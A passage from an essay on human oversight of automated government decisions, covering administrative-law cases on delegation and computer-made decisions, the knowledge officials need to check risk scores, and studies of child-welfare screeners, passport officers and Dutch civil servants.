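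Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further and argues that automation could serve those reasons better than people do. He gives the example of the US veterans' health service, which uses an algorithm to predict which patients are most at risk of suicide because its predictions are more accurate than those of experienced psychiatrists. If expertise means getting the right answer, an agency that refuses a more accurate tool is less expert than one that uses it.

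He also considers the human decisions that the machine would replace. Among the fifteen most active judges in one office that hears disability benefit claims, some granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent. Differences between the cases could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai develop the point, arguing that people forget things, get tired and have prejudices, so the fair comparison is between two flawed procedures. A real computer will always look worse if critics compare it with an ideal official.

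Coglianese observes that American courts have never asked agencies for exhaustive reasons. An inspector who fines a food company for storing perishable goods at the wrong temperature has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could defend an opaque algorithm in the same way, by stating the algorithm's goal and testing it. Before dropping the old procedure, the agency would run the algorithm on randomly chosen cases that people were also deciding in the usual way, and a panel of experts would examine the disagreements.

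Coglianese accepts that people in serious trouble want somebody to listen to them, which automated decisions would still not provide. He would have courts consider a right to human empathy, but he opposes a right to a human decision because it would preserve human errors as well as sympathy.

This is a good argument for careful automation, but neither Arkansas nor Michigan was careful. Testing a few hundred random cases would very probably have exposed the Arkansas system's mishandling of cerebral palsy, and would certainly have exposed the Michigan system's 85 per cent error rate. Coglianese would condemn both systems as readily as Calo and Citron do.

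The thermometer comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what temperature is and an inspector can check a reading with a second thermometer, whereas no instrument can measure how many hours of care Ethel Jacobs needed. To check the algorithm's answer, the state needed people who understood both her condition and the programme's purpose. Coglianese's own test depends on such people to decide the sample cases and then judge the disagreements, so an agency that lets its nurses go after automating will have nobody to test the next version.

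### Whose expertise counts

Calo and Citron focus mostly on whether officials understand the system they use. Coglianese thinks it is enough for the agency as a whole to employ people who can design, test and audit it. American law is closer to Coglianese's view. In 1936 the Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that fixed charges at the Kansas City stockyards. It held that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence, but that assistants may sift and analyse it first.

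Officials can reasonably rely, up to a point, on expertise they do not have. The head of a medicines regulator signs approvals based on work by chemists, statisticians and doctors, and could not repeat most of that work. Similarly, no official who checks an automated output will know everything about the model.

Knowledge held elsewhere in the agency helps the cleaner only if someone applies it to her case. Suppose a data analyst at the benefits agency knows that the tax file records the date of payment, while the official has the payslip and knows that wages count in the month of the work. Together they know enough to cancel the penalty, but if they never speak, the cleaner still has to pay it. The official therefore needs to know enough to see that the rule does not fit the case, and she needs to be able to send the case to someone who can change the rule.

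### Expertise, law and votes

Courts in Arkansas ruled against the state over inadequate notice, not officials' lack of expertise. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the state had not given Jacobs proper notice, but it rejected her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards. Seven other people then won in state court because the official notice of the new rule had never mentioned the algorithm. The trial judge, whose angry remarks Calo and Citron quote, later held the agency in contempt for issuing an emergency rule. The state's supreme court reversed the contempt order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), available on Justia.

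Michigan's case also concerned procedure. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state announced a settlement that October.

One could argue that officials' expertise has little to do with the legitimacy of their powers. On this view, an official may use a power because a statute gives it to her, she follows a fair procedure, and voters can remove the politicians above her. Her skill affects only how well she does the job. The view has much in its favour, since few people think that a brilliant official may fine people without legal authority or that a mediocre one loses her authority.

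In Arkansas, though, those other supports failed along with the expertise. When state legislators reviewed the new rule at a hearing in December 2015, the agency sought their approval without mentioning the algorithm, so they could hardly control its use. The agency also wrote to people in the programme, telling them they would "continue to receive the same services". Fair notice also depends on officials' knowledge. The federal court ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours unless it explained the specific reasons for the cut in writing, which an agency cannot do if it does not know them.

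An agency without expertise will struggle to tell legislators what they are approving, or to tell Jacobs why she lost eleven hours, even though expertise is not what makes its power lawful. Calo and Citron make a stronger claim, but this one is enough to explain why an official's knowledge matters to the people she has power over. It applies to state agencies and agencies in other countries as well as to US federal agencies.

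### What judges still leave to agencies

American courts used to defer to agencies, and this was part of the evidence that American law respects expertise. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Calo and Citron relied on this deference in 2021, and Coglianese called its future "uncertain at best".

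The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority said that courts are responsible for interpreting ambiguous laws, and that agencies have no special skill at it.

Judges still give weight to agencies' expertise in other ways. An agency's interpretation can still persuade a judge, particularly if the agency adopted it early, has applied it consistently and knows the subject well. A statute may also give the agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate". The judge then decides how much discretion the agency has and whether it reasoned properly in using it. Judges also still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy judgements. In a 2025 case about a proposed railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decisions about how much to include in an environmental review.

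Since *Loper Bright*, courts defer to federal agencies on less, and mostly on fact-finding and technical judgement. For example, it would still be mainly for a federal agency to decide whether a particular claimant worked in a particular week, provided it had evidence. An agency that does not understand its own data has the least to offer on such questions. The ruling binds only courts reviewing federal agencies, but Michigan's supreme court had refused to be bound by agencies' interpretations since 2008, and Arkansas's since 2020.

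### A power given to a named officer

A statute often gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister or "an officer". English courts start from the rule that this person must exercise it. They relaxed the rule in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after an official had signed an order requisitioning a factory. The court treated his act as the minister's own, because no minister could do everything personally and each answered to Parliament for the department. But the law can still require a minister to act personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because no Secretary of State had personally considered his detention, as the law required.

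An official who formally holds a power can still fail to exercise it, either through improper delegation or by fettering her discretion. Improper delegation happens when somebody else in effect makes the decision. In 1970 a court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel, because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. Fettering of discretion happens when an official applies a rule so rigidly that she stops considering whether a case might be an exception. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, also in 1970, the House of Lords considered the Board's policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25. The company had bought a vast number of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges held that the policy was lawful so long as the Board would listen to anyone with something new to say.

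Neither case involved a computer, but similar problems can arise with automated decisions. An official who confirms every flag without reading the file has left the decision to the system. An agency that programs a £200 threshold and gives nobody the authority to depart from it has fettered any discretion the statute gave it.

In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a tribunal considered whether a computer can be an officer. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, had sent a company automated penalties for a late tax return. The statute allowed an authorised officer to impose such penalties. The tribunal held that the officer had to be a human being, found no evidence that one had made the decision, and cancelled the penalties.

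The wording of the statute was crucial. A year earlier, in *Donaldson v HMRC*, the Court of Appeal had considered penalties of £10 a day that were payable if "HMRC decide" to charge them. HMRC had decided in advance to charge everyone whose return was three months late, and its computer applied that decision to each taxpayer. The court held that this was enough because Parliament had not required a separate decision about each taxpayer. On that reasoning, officials who understand the policy can exercise the power once for thousands of people.

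Parliament removed the difficulty with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. HMRC may now do, by computer or otherwise, anything that an officer may do under tax legislation. The section also applies to past actions, except where a court or tribunal had ruled against HMRC before 11 March 2020 and the ruling still stood. Khan Properties kept its victory, but a company making the same argument today would lose. It could still appeal on the ground that it had a reasonable excuse for filing late, and somebody would then have to consider the excuse.

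In Australia, the lack of human thought behind an automated letter worked against a taxpayer. A tax official keyed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind as well as announce it, and that the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest.

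Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with how governments now work, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by showing that nobody had thought about it. His view seems fairer to the recipient of such a letter, who cannot know what the official was thinking. The majority's view would also allow an agency to avoid review by having its officials give matters less thought, though the agency could not then rely on the letter either.

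Some Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's. Under the country's social security legislation, the head of the department may arrange for a program to make decisions, which the law then treats as the department head's own. Claimants therefore know whose decision to appeal against, but this rule does not require anyone in the department to understand how the program reached it.

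## What does an overseer need to know?

An official could find the one mistake in the cleaner's flag by opening a payslip. Some flags contain several mistakes, and finding each one may require a different kind of knowledge.

Suppose the benefits agency adds a learned risk score to its coded rule. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the screen labels anyone above 70 "high risk". A school cook declared £600 of wages for June, but the tax file shows £1,000, so the rule flags the £400 gap. The cook's risk score is 82. An official takes over the case from a colleague on leave, who left a note calling the cook's explanation "not credible". The penalty would be wrong, but the screen doesn't make that obvious.

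### The law and the facts

Domain expertise begins with the legal test, which lists what must be true before the agency may act. The cook must have had earnings that count, failed to declare them, and had no good reason for failing to do so. The system compares two figures, which helps to show whether he declared his earnings but not why he didn't.

The official also has to know what evidence satisfies each part of the test, and how sure the law requires her to be. A payroll total is some evidence of earnings, though a payslip is better because it separates wages from expenses and arrears. Evidence of a good reason might be a doctor's letter, a record of a phone call or just the claimant's own account, if the official believes it.

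The cook's £400 gap included £150 in pay for an extra shift. He had phoned the agency to ask whether to declare it, and an adviser had wrongly told him not to. The phone log shows a call about an extra shift but not what the adviser said. An official who knows the law will recognise that bad advice from the agency can be a good reason for not declaring income, so she will look for the call. A more accurate data match would not help, because he did earn the £150 and did not declare it.

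Much of this expertise is knowing which facts never reach the system. Advisers give wrong answers on the phone, some employers hand out payslips weeks late, and a claimant's teenage daughter may be filling in his forms. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that overseers sometimes need social or cultural knowledge to assess a risk correctly. Such knowledge could have helped the US officials who barred East African grocers from accepting food stamps.

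Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, questions whether designers can build systems that meet all the requirements that statutes and administrative law place on a decision. If they can't, the official has to know which requirements she must meet herself.

### The score and the data

The agency's model learned from past flags, so the cook's score of 82 predicts whether an official, perhaps a hurried one, would confirm a flag like this one. An overseer could mistake it for an 82 per cent chance that the cook hid money.

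Somebody chose the cut-off for the "high risk" label, perhaps to match the number of cases the office had enough staff to handle. Claimants who score 71 and 95 get the same label, but a claimant who scores 69 gets a different one. The cut-off is unrelated to how much proof the law requires.

The official also needs to know how the data was produced. The cook's employer had reported £250 of his June pay under the wrong code and then again under the right one, and the tax file counted both, bringing the total to £1,000. He had earned £750, so the gap was only £150, too small for the rule to flag. He has not uploaded a June payslip, so an official who knows only the law has no reason to doubt the £1,000, but one who knows how the tax file handles corrections can look for two entries of the same amount.

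Denmark has had a similar problem with pay data. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) describes an illness-benefit system that relies on the tax authority's codes for different types of pay. The tax authority sometimes changed the codes without clear warning, so pay figures in the benefit system were missing or wrong, which could lead to wrong decisions. The benefit offices were formally responsible for those decisions, although the cause was in another authority's database.

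An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Of the agency's 1,000 monthly flags, 100 are wrong. Suppose 200 of the flags concern people with irregular hours, like the cook, and 60 of those are wrong, compared with 40 of the other 800. The error rate is then 30 per cent for people with irregular hours and 5 per cent for everyone else. An official who knows only the overall rate of 10 per cent will spend too little time on the first group. Gaube and colleagues point out that fairness between groups has to be monitored across many decisions, so she is unlikely to discover the difference from her own cases and needs an analyst to tell her.

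She also needs to know which group a rate is a percentage of. If 20,000 claimants declared everything correctly that month, the 100 wrong flags affected one in 200 of them. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent even though one flag in ten is wrong. The official sees only flagged claimants, so one in ten is the figure that matters to her.

### How people use the output

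Interaction knowledge includes knowing when people trust an output too much or too little. Sterz and colleagues explain that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". People who are too confident in their own judgement make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs. An official may also show selective adherence, following an output when it fits what she already believes and discounting it when it doesn't. If she thinks catering staff often work for cash, she may accept the cook's high score without question and doubt a low score for the next cook.

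Order matters because a number that people see first can anchor their judgment, so that they notice evidence that agrees with it more readily than evidence against it. The first official on the cook's case had "high risk" in red at the top of her screen when she phoned him. She noticed that he hesitated over dates, but she did not look for his earlier call to the agency.

The official who takes over the case may think that a high score and a colleague's disbelief are two separate signs of guilt, but she has only one if the score caused the disbelief. To catch this error, she has to know how a score can affect a conversation, and then ring the cook herself. Legal knowledge would not reveal the error, because officials are entitled to judge whether somebody is telling the truth. Knowledge of the model would not reveal it either, because the model worked as its designers intended.

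Baum and Laux classify relationships between people and machines by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement independently. That question is also useful for oversight. One of their examples is an intensive care doctor whose idea of a dangerous patient has come to depend on years of computer alerts. She keeps that idea even when she overrides an alert. A fraud official could similarly learn what a suspicious claimant looks like from the scores she is meant to check. Hiding the score for one case would not undo that, so she may need a second opinion from someone who has not spent years with the system.

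Managers can use interaction knowledge to change how officials work. They might put the phone log beside the score, or show the score only after the official has recorded her own view. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before deciding seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, though people like the system less. Either measure can fail when the workload is too heavy, since an official with 30 seconds per flag will not form much of a view of her own.

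### Divided expertise in Denmark

Roehl and Crompvoets studied how Danish public bodies combined "material and algorithmic expertise". Material expertise is the ability to understand the world of the people whom decisions affect, and algorithmic expertise is the ability to operate and understand the decision system. Between October 2019 and December 2020, Roehl conducted 60 interviews and watched officials at work in four areas: illness benefits, support for returning to work after long illness, farm subsidies and property valuation for tax. The property system was still being introduced, so the study has no findings on its staff's expertise.

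Some of the staff who handled illness benefits did not fully understand the system's logic. Staff who handled farm subsidies tended to know too little about farming, and Roehl and Crompvoets found no systematic effort to teach them about it.

In the back-to-work service, one experienced caseworker told clients in advance what the system's automatic messages would mean, because she found the messages "cold" and some of her clients had been out of work for a long time. She thought that some colleagues did the same, but they didn't really discuss it with their manager. If she left, the service might lose a useful practice without noticing.

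The farm subsidy agency made the most deliberate attempt to combine expertise. It put lawyers, specialists in the decision process and IT staff in small teams, each responsible for part of the system. The teams worked on the legal guidance and configured the software at the same time, so a lawyer could object before a mistake affected any farmer. The agency still struggled to keep track of small changes to its data and software, and good teamwork at the design stage had not given its caseworkers the knowledge of farming they needed.

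In three of the four areas, managers used figures from the system to track how many decisions their staff handled, but they struggled to judge the quality of those decisions or gave it little attention. In illness benefits, managers struggled to oversee both quantity and quality, and one head of department asked whether they had to oversee fully automated decisions at all. Managers tended to think the IT department was responsible, and the researchers found no official document that divided the responsibility between units. Four areas in one country cannot show how common these problems are. But Denmark is among the most experienced users of digital government, so less experienced countries have little reason to expect better oversight.

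### What knowledge does not supply

An official could know everything described so far and still fail to stop the cook's penalty. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
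- Self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which she may not manage if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to hold her attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

The three kinds of knowledge mostly serve epistemic access, although interaction knowledge may also help an official notice that her attention is slipping. Knowing more about the tax file will not help her if her cancellations need a supervisor's approval and the supervisor never gives it. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of power to cancel a "pseudo-option".

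Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for reducing a risk. On that view, an official who could not have known about the cook's duplicate payment is not to blame for missing it, even if her name is on the notice. They reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they do not say how much of each is enough in a particular job.

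They also use the conditions to examine Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 lists what overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand and do. The list covers a system's limits, its output and automation bias, but it does not mention the system's inputs, and the cook's case depends on one.

Gaube and colleagues turn oversight into questions that an agency can ask about its own staff and systems. Does the overseer have the right information? Can she notice it, and does she interpret it correctly? Is she able to act, and is the action feasible? In the cook's case, the overseer might not have the right information because the phone log is in another program. She might not notice a correction because the only sign of it is a two-letter code in small type. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system,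 they found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the work to the other.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, into questions for firms that build recruitment tools. These firms may rely on another company's language model and be unable to find out enough about it. An employer that buys the tool may then struggle to oversee it, however well it trains its staff, because they lack the necessary information.

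### Who needs to know what

The table shows one way to divide the knowledge at the benefits agency.

| Role | Must know in depth | Must know in outline | Must be able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line reviewer | The legal test and its evidence; what each figure on the screen records; how the score may sway her | What the score predicts; which groups get more wrong flags | A lawyer, a data analyst, and someone who can suspend a faulty rule |
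| Supervisor | How staff treat flags; how workload and layout affect them | Error rates by group; recent changes to the data | The analyst, the configurer and appeal officers |
| Appeal officer | The legal test; what the output can and cannot prove | Known faults; what the first official saw, and in what order | The claimant, the first official, and an analyst with no part in the decision |
| Buyer or configurer | The target, data, error rates and cut-off | The legal test; how staff will use the screen | The supplier, lawyers and front-line staff |
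| Senior accountable official | The legal power in use; who is responsible for each part; when to suspend the system | Main error rates; how many errors staff catch | Heads of law, data and operations, and an outside auditor |

The supervisor needs more interaction knowledge than anyone else because she can compare officials with one another. If one official confirms every flag after lunch, the supervisor can see it in the records, but the official may not realise she is doing it.

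The last column matters as much as the others. A reviewer who suspects a duplicate payment needs an answer before the notice goes out, so the analyst must have time to reply. Front-line staff also need a way to tell the configurer what they find. Otherwise, the agency will correct the cook's record but keep flagging everyone else whose employer fixes a payroll code.

### Technical knowledge or good warnings?

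People disagree about how much technical detail a front-line official needs to know. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific skills, including an understanding of how models behave and fail. Roehl and Crompvoets think algorithmic expertise is of the utmost importance for officials who work with a decision system every day. But these officials might only need someone to tell them reliably where the system goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues' conditions allow for this, since an overseer needs to know only enough to do her job.

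Officials' limited time is a good argument for relying on warnings. Learning statistics for a week takes time away from benefits law or talking to claimants, and the Danish study found that algorithmic expertise may come at the expense of material expertise.

A small study of people checking an AI grader gives some support to both sides. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check the AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, which a good warning could help them do. But they also wanted to understand how it reached its decisions. None of them was deciding whether to fine anybody, and the study recorded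 their preferences, which may differ from what would help them catch the most errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what "technical" means. Roehl and Crompvoets ask officials to operate and understand a system, not to build one. Gaube and colleagues expect agencies to spread oversight across several people, so the official with the cook's file doesn't need every skill they describe. She needs to know that the model was trained to predict past officials' decisions and that the tax file can count a payment twice, but not how the model weighs its inputs.

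She can learn both things from a warning if it is specific enough. If it reads "Corrected payments may appear twice, so look for matching amounts," she knows exactly what to check and needs no statistics to do it. A vague warning such as "This score may be inaccurate" gives her nothing to do, much like the COMPAS warning to Wisconsin's judges.

However, warnings cover only faults that somebody has already found. When the Danish tax authority changed its codes without clear notice, nobody could have warned the benefit offices' staff in time. The first official to meet a new fault has to notice that a figure looks odd, which requires knowing roughly where the figure comes from. Front-line officials therefore need specific warnings, a working knowledge of the data and an analyst they can call. In a small office with no analyst, a front-line official will have to learn more.

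Agencies can also reduce the technical knowledge their staff need by choosing a simpler system. Denmark's property valuation model compares each property with 15 others nearby and lists the main differences. A head of department said that more aggressive machine learning would have given better results, but the agency chose a method it could explain to citizens. An official who knows the neighbourhood can look at the 15 properties and see, for example, that one has a sea view.

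## Does experience in the field help officials catch wrong outputs?

Experience in the field has helped people catch wrong outputs in some jobs but not in others. Researchers have studied child-welfare workers, passport officers, civil servants and bank staff, and in some of these jobs the experienced people did no better than students. An official who has handled benefit claims for twenty years has more domain expertise than a new recruit, but she may not stop more of the 100 wrong flags that the agency's system raises each month.

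The number of flags an official overrides is a poor measure of her skill at catching wrong outputs. If a system flags 1,000 people for penalties, 100 of them wrongly, an official who cancelled every third flag without opening a file would stop about 33 of the wrong penalties, but also 300 of the 900 right ones. A skilled official cancels a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones. Measuring that skill requires knowing which flags were wrong, which is hard to establish in a working office.

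### A software fault in Allegheny County

A mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers this information. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers either screen a report in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be placed in care outside the home or be reported again. The call worker sees a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement outside the home is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", although the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

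The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of the real entries, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been, then compared it with the score the worker saw and the worker's decision. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

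The workers took the tool into account. Of the reports that the model, with correct data, would have labelled mandatory, they screened in 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. But they did not always follow the label. They screened in 66 per cent of all the reports that carried it and only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

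Scores that were too low misled them even less. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers investigated, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. The call workers seem to have noticed dangers that the faulty scores did not reflect. They were worse at noticing when a score was too high, except at the very top of the scale.

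The "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted from the right data, so it can still be wrong about the child. Most scores shown to workers were also equal or close to the correct ones. A report that showed 18 instead of 17 counts as wrongly labelled, but a worker might have had good reasons to investigate it. The 57 per cent is therefore not an error rate. The difference between wrongly and correctly labelled reports is more informative, and it reflects well on the workers' judgement.

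De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggest two main reasons for them. First, the workers had information from the call and could open the administrative records, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. Second, they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without a score. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not vary either condition to see which mattered. They ask whether workers who started after the tool arrived would have done as well. An agency that has used a score for ten years needs to know, because few of its staff may have worked without one.

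The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers its inputs might have helped them discover the fault, but might also have persuaded them to stop opening the records. Generative AI makes the second possibility more worrying because its output can be mistaken for a summary of the file, whereas the workers in Allegheny County saw only a number. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, an experienced referee could still find a mistake in the software's draft ruling by reading the transcript, but the draft would give her a reason to skip the transcript.

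### Caseworkers who kept to their first decision

Experienced staff may also resist a system whether or not it is right. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county had recently introduced a tool that used 460 items of data from child welfare and public benefits records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A child with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance of removal from home within two years, compared with less than 5 per cent for a child with a score below 9. In a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score.

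The recordings cover 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history and the new allegation, discussed what to do, and only then looked up the score, which they had been told to take into account in the final decision. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, and could identify only two decisions that a high score had changed.

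When the score agreed with the team, the caseworkers said it made sense and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers, one of whom said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When the score disagreed with them, they usually looked for faults in the tool and kept their decision.

Some of the faults were real. The score did not account for the new allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could score very low. The caseworkers also knew things that the data did not show, such as whether a family was already getting help or which parent a child actually stayed with at night. Despite having a lot of domain expertise, they did not know much about the system. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. All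 of them had received three hours of training on the tool, yet some said they had not read the materials or did not know where the data came from.

The caseworkers clearly did not suffer from automation bias, but that is different from catching errors, since a team that ignores every score also ignores the correct ones. They also welcomed scores that agreed with them and explained away the rest, which looks like selective adherence, though a welcome score could do little harm when the team had already decided. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

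Douglas County's order of work suggests that when managers try to prevent anchoring by hiding a score until an official has formed her own view, the score may have very little influence. People who have just debated a case and reached a decision are reluctant to reopen it. Whether that is good depends on how often the officials are right when they disagree with the tool, which an agency has to measure.

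### Long service and specialist training

Studies of passport officers provide a clearer test, because researchers can give the officers cases with known answers. When somebody applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software compares their photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the closest matches. An officer then checks whether the applicant already has a passport under another name.

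In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test of this task from real passport photographs. Participants had 18 seconds to compare an applicant's photograph with eight others that the software had ranked as similar. They had to pick out an older photograph of the applicant, which was there half the time, or say that it was not there.

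| Group | People tested | Average years at the passport office | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 8.2 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 | 69.1% |

Passport officers who used the software in their daily work checked an average of 60 such lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the officers, without catching any fraud. The officers had worked at the office for between two months and 26 years, and those who had served longest were no more accurate than the newcomers.

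The specialist examiners did much better, although they had worked at the office for fewer years on average. Two of them had also spent more than 15 years comparing faces and documents elsewhere. Examiners investigate suspected fraud, receive more training than reviewers and spend much more of their day studying faces. They did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant's older photograph was in the list, they were as likely as anyone else to say that it wasn't.

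The study cannot show that training was the reason the examiners did better. There were only seven of them, and people with a natural talent for faces may have been more inclined to stay in the job. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), gives some reason to doubt that training was the cause. It tested officers who compared photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to the length of their experience or training.

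In the 2015 test, too, individual officers' scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by testing how well they match faces. A later study of the same office, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, examined which staff should check the lists and how to select them.

Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, the reviewers had no information beyond the system's output. They saw only photographs, and knowing passport law well does not help anyone recognise a stranger. The software also made their task harder by picking out the most similar faces from more than a million photographs. Algorithms newer than the one tested may include the right face in the list more often, but an officer still has to recognise it. Long sessions and time pressure can make this harder. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments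 in which each made people worse at spotting mismatched faces.

Medicine offers a comparison with more highly trained people. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with an AI's help. That figure does not show how often they were wrong, but their clinical training evidently had not made them immune to this bias.

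### What officials already believe

Experience also gives people expectations about the public, and these can influence which outputs they question. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this with experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score out of ten that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had.

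In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent did when it came from consultants. Most people went by the written evaluation instead. A second experiment, with 904 people, again found no significant difference between the two sources. In some versions of this experiment, the researchers also gave the low-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname to see whether people would more readily accept her bad score. They repeated the exercise with 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed the low-scoring teacher.

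| Who decided | Source of the score | Teacher with a Dutch surname | Teacher with a Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Members of the public | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across the algorithm and consultant groups combined, members of the public dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname more often (12.3 per cent against 8.6 per cent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see this as selective adherence, but the evidence is thin. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. Most of the difference also comes from people who believed that consultants had produced the score. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the difference was one percentage point,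 though the experiment was too small to establish that the source mattered.

The civil servants did the opposite. They were less likely to follow a low score if it came from an algorithm, and less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal is a more plausible explanation than professional experience. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud and made them repay, in some cases, tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the civil servants received the survey the following month.

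A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow consultants. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought looked best, because a panel with links to the government had invited them. The effect of the scandal may not have lasted, which the experiment could not test.

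The scandal is better evidence about experienced officials than the survey is. Tax officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selections and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Like the call workers in Allegheny County, these officials had access to evidence that the system lacked, but this did not protect the families.

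The experiments also measured people's willingness to disagree with a score, which is weak evidence of their ability to recognise a bad one. The researchers told participants that the score was 95 per cent accurate, so overriding it was not obviously right. Participants also made only one decision, with a clear written evaluation beside the score. An official reviewing her thousandth flag is in a very different position, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they get used to reliable systems.

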